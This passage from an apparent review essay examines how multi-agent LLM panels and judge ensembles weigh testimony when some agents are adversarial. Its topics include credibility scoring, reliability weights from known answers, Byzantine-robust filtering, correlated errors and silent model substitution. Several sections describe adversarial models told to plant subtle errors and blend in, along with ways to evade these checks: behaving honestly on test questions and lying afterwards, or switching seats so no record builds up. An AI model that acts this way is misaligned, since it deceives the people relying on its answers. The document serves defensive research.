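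Differences in taste help attackers. In their paper on subjectivity, Wang and colleagues let honest witnesses rate the same experience differently. With three possible ratings and honest witnesses who always agree, attackers can hide the truth completely only if at most a third of the witnesses are honest. In one of their examples with differing tastes, attackers can do so even if 55% are honest, because some honest ratings already look like errors and the attackers need to add less noise. Grouping witnesses who rate alike recovers some of the lost information on average. Wang and colleagues advise against excluding a whole group unless it has so few honest members that its ratings could be worthless. A truster that sets this limit too high loses useful information.

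## What changes when the witnesses are language-model agents?

When the witnesses are language models, they are usually several models that answer the same question, or *judges*, models that grade somebody else's answer. The truster has to decide which answer to accept. It can question the models as often as it likes, including on questions whose answers it already knows, so it can learn how reliable they are much faster than it could with human witnesses. A buyer on eBay would need years to learn this about one stranger's ratings.

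Since 2025, researchers have built both kinds of defence for such panels. As of December 2026, no study seems to compare credibility weighting directly with a filter that keeps no record, although one comes fairly close.

### Learning credibility from a judge's marks

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent in a team a credibility score, which starts at 0.5. For each question, the system works as follows:

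1. Every agent drafts an answer. Some pairs of agents then exchange messages and may revise their answers.
2. A coordinator, itself a language model, reads the answers and the credibility scores and writes the team's answer.
3. An outside judge gives this answer a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it.
4. The system multiplies each agent's score by 1 + η × contribution × r, where η is the learning rate.

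The published examples don't quite follow step 4. After one wrong answer with a reward of −1, agents with a contribution of 0.20 kept their scores, and an agent with a contribution of 0.15 gained. The numbers fit a rule that first subtracts the average contribution, with a learning rate of about 0.1. Under that rule, an agent with twice the average contribution to a wrong answer loses 2% of its score. It would take about 34 such failures to halve the score, whereas the weighted majority algorithm can halve a weight after one mistake.

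The rule also scores agents on their influence, which can differ from their accuracy. In the same example, the team answered C, but the correct answer was D. The agent that lost credibility had switched to D by the end, but the judge held it most responsible for the error. The agent that gained credibility had never answered D.

In the main tests, two honest agents worked with three that were told to plant subtle errors. All five ran on the same small model, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. With Qwen2.5 agents, showing the coordinator the credibility scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 17.5% to 43% on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics. The scores helped in nearly every setting, but Mistral agents lost seven points on research questions when they communicated in a chain.

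A simple majority vote did better than the credibility scores on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversaries sometimes moved to the correct answer during the discussion, which made them weaker opponents than their number suggests. The researchers also attribute the result to the judge's mistakes about what each agent had contributed.

The method depends heavily on that judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller LLaMA 3.2 cut the Qwen2.5 agents' accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. On programming problems, where GPT-4o mini often approved faulty code, the team solved at most 16%, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be simpler to have the judge do the task itself. In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agents rate one another,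 which seems likely to bring back the problem of dishonest ratings.

### Learning credibility from known answers

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, test the witnesses in advance. They give a council of three models about 25 questions with known answers and estimate each model's reliability μ, the probability that it supports the correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, its vote then has the weight

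log(μ / (1 − μ))

A model that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer. Reversing the vote is a simple version of the translation that BLADE performs.

In the experiments, honest models had measured reliabilities of 0.55 to 0.66 and adversaries 0.18 to 0.24. Reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give weights of 0.41 and −1.39. An adversary's report is more informative to the truster than an honest model's because adversaries are wrong more consistently than honest models are right. If one honest model and two adversaries all call a claim true, the weights sum to −2.37, which gives the claim a probability of 0.09.

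Stan and Napoletano tested the council (Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano) on 1,500 claims, three times each. The adversaries were real language models instructed to argue for a plausible wrong answer and blend in. The table shows how often each method reached the right verdict.

| Method | No adversaries | One of three | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73% | 57% | 37% |
| Majority vote among models with a better-than-chance record | 73% | 75% | 66% |
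| One reliability per model | 75% | 79% | 73% |
| A table of error rates per model | 76% | 81% | 89% |
| Dawid and Skene's method, without known answers | 66% | 66% | 18% |

The second row is the closest to a direct comparison. Its method uses a record of each model, as weighting does, but then either removes the model or counts its vote in full. Removal did worse than weighting on these claims. With two adversaries, this is probably because removal leaves only one honest model. But on four-option questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, removal was right 77% of the time with one adversary, compared with 73% and 75% for the two weighting methods. Ordinary logistic regression on the same records was right 81% of the time.

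Dawid and Skene's method failed because it treated the two adversaries' matching reports as correct. As few as 25 known answers are enough to prevent this error.

Language models also influence one another, unlike the witnesses in the older simulations. Honest models sometimes gave up correct answers when the adversaries challenged them together. With two adversaries, the method with one reliability per model rose from about 73% to 93% when Stan and Napoletano used only the answers from before the discussion. A truster should therefore collect testimonies before the witnesses hear from each other, at least if some may be hostile.

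If a model behaved well on the known questions and turned hostile afterwards, the council kept trusting it until the next round of testing. Adversaries that changed seats between questions could also defeat the method, because no seat built up a bad record.

A language-model truster may not need a formula to judge its witnesses. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models that read a history of interactions picked out the most reliable peer more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

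### Filtering answers without a record

A buyer can't tell from a rating whether a seller is honest, but a language model can often check another model's reasoning. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, use this to filter answers without remembering who gave them. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer for correctness, from 0 to 1.
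2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores them in the same way.
3. Among the neighbours that score lower than its own answer, it discards the lowest, up to a fixed number F.
4. It revises its answer using the remaining ones and their scores, then returns to step 2.

The filter judges neighbours by the agent's own judgement, so it doesn't need most of them to be honest. But an agent that is confidently wrong can discard the neighbours that would have corrected it, a danger Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Muller and colleagues criticise a similar mistake in the deviation test.

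The main experiments used four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that sent poor answers and claimed complete confidence in them. F was 3, and the agents went through six rounds. The baseline, CP-WBFT, relies on agents' self-reported confidence. In a test on 100 competition mathematics problems, the strong agents ran on GPT-4o mini and the weak ones on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A majority vote of the honest agents was right 78% to 79% of the time with the filter and 38% to 49% with the baseline. With four GPT-5.6-sol agents and three adversaries on problems from HMMT-25, a mathematics tournament, the vote was right 93% of the time with the filter and 10% with the baseline.

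CP-WBFT is a weak baseline because a lying agent can claim any confidence level. A method that learned credibility from past answers would have been a harder test. The GPT-5.6-sol agents had also solved every tournament problem before consulting anyone, so the filter only limited the harm from consulting others. The filter was more useful for small models. On 500 mathematics problems, weak Qwen agents improved from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and strong ones from 68% to about 71%.

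*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) limits the influence of outliers without removing them. Evaluator models score every answer on five criteria. For each answer, the system finds the *geometric median* of the scores, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then picks the answer with the best result. A few extreme scores move the geometric median much less than they would move an average.

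Jo and Park added dishonest evaluators to an example with eight honest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave a bad answer full marks and every other answer zero. The system chose an honest answer when there were six dishonest evaluators but chose the bad answer when there were seven, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority. Based on the published totals, an ordinary median would have kept the best honest answers ahead, 66 to 39, so other robust averages may be worth trying. Jo and Park also report 71% accuracy on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, against 64% and 50% for two forms of voting. But they simulated the voting by assuming which answer it would accept, so the two voting figures are weak evidence.

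### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

All these methods work better if the models make different mistakes, and often they don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of statements were related, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

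where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The majority verdict of the nine judges was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The odds that a unanimous verdict is right are therefore 10 to 1, but a truster that assumed independence would put them at about 5,000 to 1.

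Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. But the nine judges were worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where they chose the better of two responses and the correct choice was fixed in advance.

Using models from different companies reduces correlated errors less than one might hope. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each paired models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so better witnesses may be less independent.

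When most models make the same mistake, a filter that compares their answers treats a model that avoids it as an outlier. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A filter cannot help when every model makes the same mistake, as happened on 29 of Kohli's 1,000 items.

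Weights based on agreement have a related problem, because models that make the same errors raise each other's weights. Their ratings can look like those of the three colluders who reported the same coin toss, even when there is no deception. In Kohli's main test, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on one of the other datasets.

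Weights based on known answers avoid this trap, but they raised accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' error rates were all between 28% and 36%, so the weights had little difference to use. *AGORA* (2026) proves that the advantage of its reliability weights over a plain average grows with the variation in the judges' reliability. This fits the much larger effect in Stan and Napoletano's council, where some models were right 60% of the time and others 20%. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) used 18 judges and found that weighted rankings matched or beat unweighted ones, with the largest gains when judges or data were scarce.

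A truster that has items with known answers could also use them to look for the best single judge. On another of Kohli's datasets, that judge was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel. The expert-advice bound doesn't assume independent errors, and with nine judges it would guarantee accuracy at least as high as the panel's after about 260 checked items.

If nobody knows the right answers, the truster can test how the judges' scores respond to features that shouldn't matter, such as length or formatting. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses these responses to choose weights that make the combined score less sensitive to such features. This reduced the average error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges.

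### Copies and updates

Language models make it easy to create many witnesses. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries of AI agents on blockchains, lets agents leave feedback on each other. Its contracts have been live on Ethereum since January 2026. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the feedback contract stops an agent's owner or operator from rating that agent but leaves all other protection against fake reviewers to outside systems.

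Filtering such feedback can leave very little of it. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that removing suspect reviewers left 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents on three blockchains with no feedback. Keeping all the feedback is no safer, since a single top rating was enough to lift the median agent above a trust threshold of 90.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces reviews with payments, which cost money to fake. It rates a provider by the chains of payments that connect the provider to agents the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on similar buyers. But the average payment in the data was only about nine cents, so 20% may not be much money.

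A panel can also contain near-copies by accident. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two. If a truster put both on a panel of three, one set of opinions would in effect be counted twice. Credibility scores wouldn't show this, because each model could deserve its score. The truster would have to measure how often their errors coincide, as Kohli did.

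The opposite problem arises when a model changes but keeps its name or role. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The updates changed 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Part of this was noise, because a single version also changed its selection when it scored the proposals twice, but the updates added 12 to 35 percentage points to that noise. The new Qwen version was more lenient. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. This did not happen when it scored code reviews.

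Nobody seems to have measured how such a change affects a learned credibility score, but the new version probably keeps the old one's weight until enough errors accumulate. A filter without a record has no old weight to correct, but it might not remove the new Mistral judge's ratings either. If the judge keeps repeating a score close to the panel's average, that score will rarely look like an outlier.

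*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider can secretly serve a different model from the one it advertises, so the truster may not know that anything has changed. Outputs can reveal the substitution. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimated the share of substituted answers at 0.53 on average when the base model was different, but at only 0.04 when the same model ran with a slightly different randomness setting.

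A more direct check is to give the judge the same human-labeled items repeatedly. Because the items and labels never change, a shift in the scores must come from the judge (*Who Drifted*, 2026). Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before switching to a new version of the judge. When they tried it on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, they found that the new judge was stricter, and a larger test confirmed this.

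Stan and Napoletano needed only about 25 known answers to learn a model's reliability, so a truster could start a new record after every update to the model. The truster would have to keep the test questions secret, because an adversary that recognised them could answer them honestly and lie about everything else.
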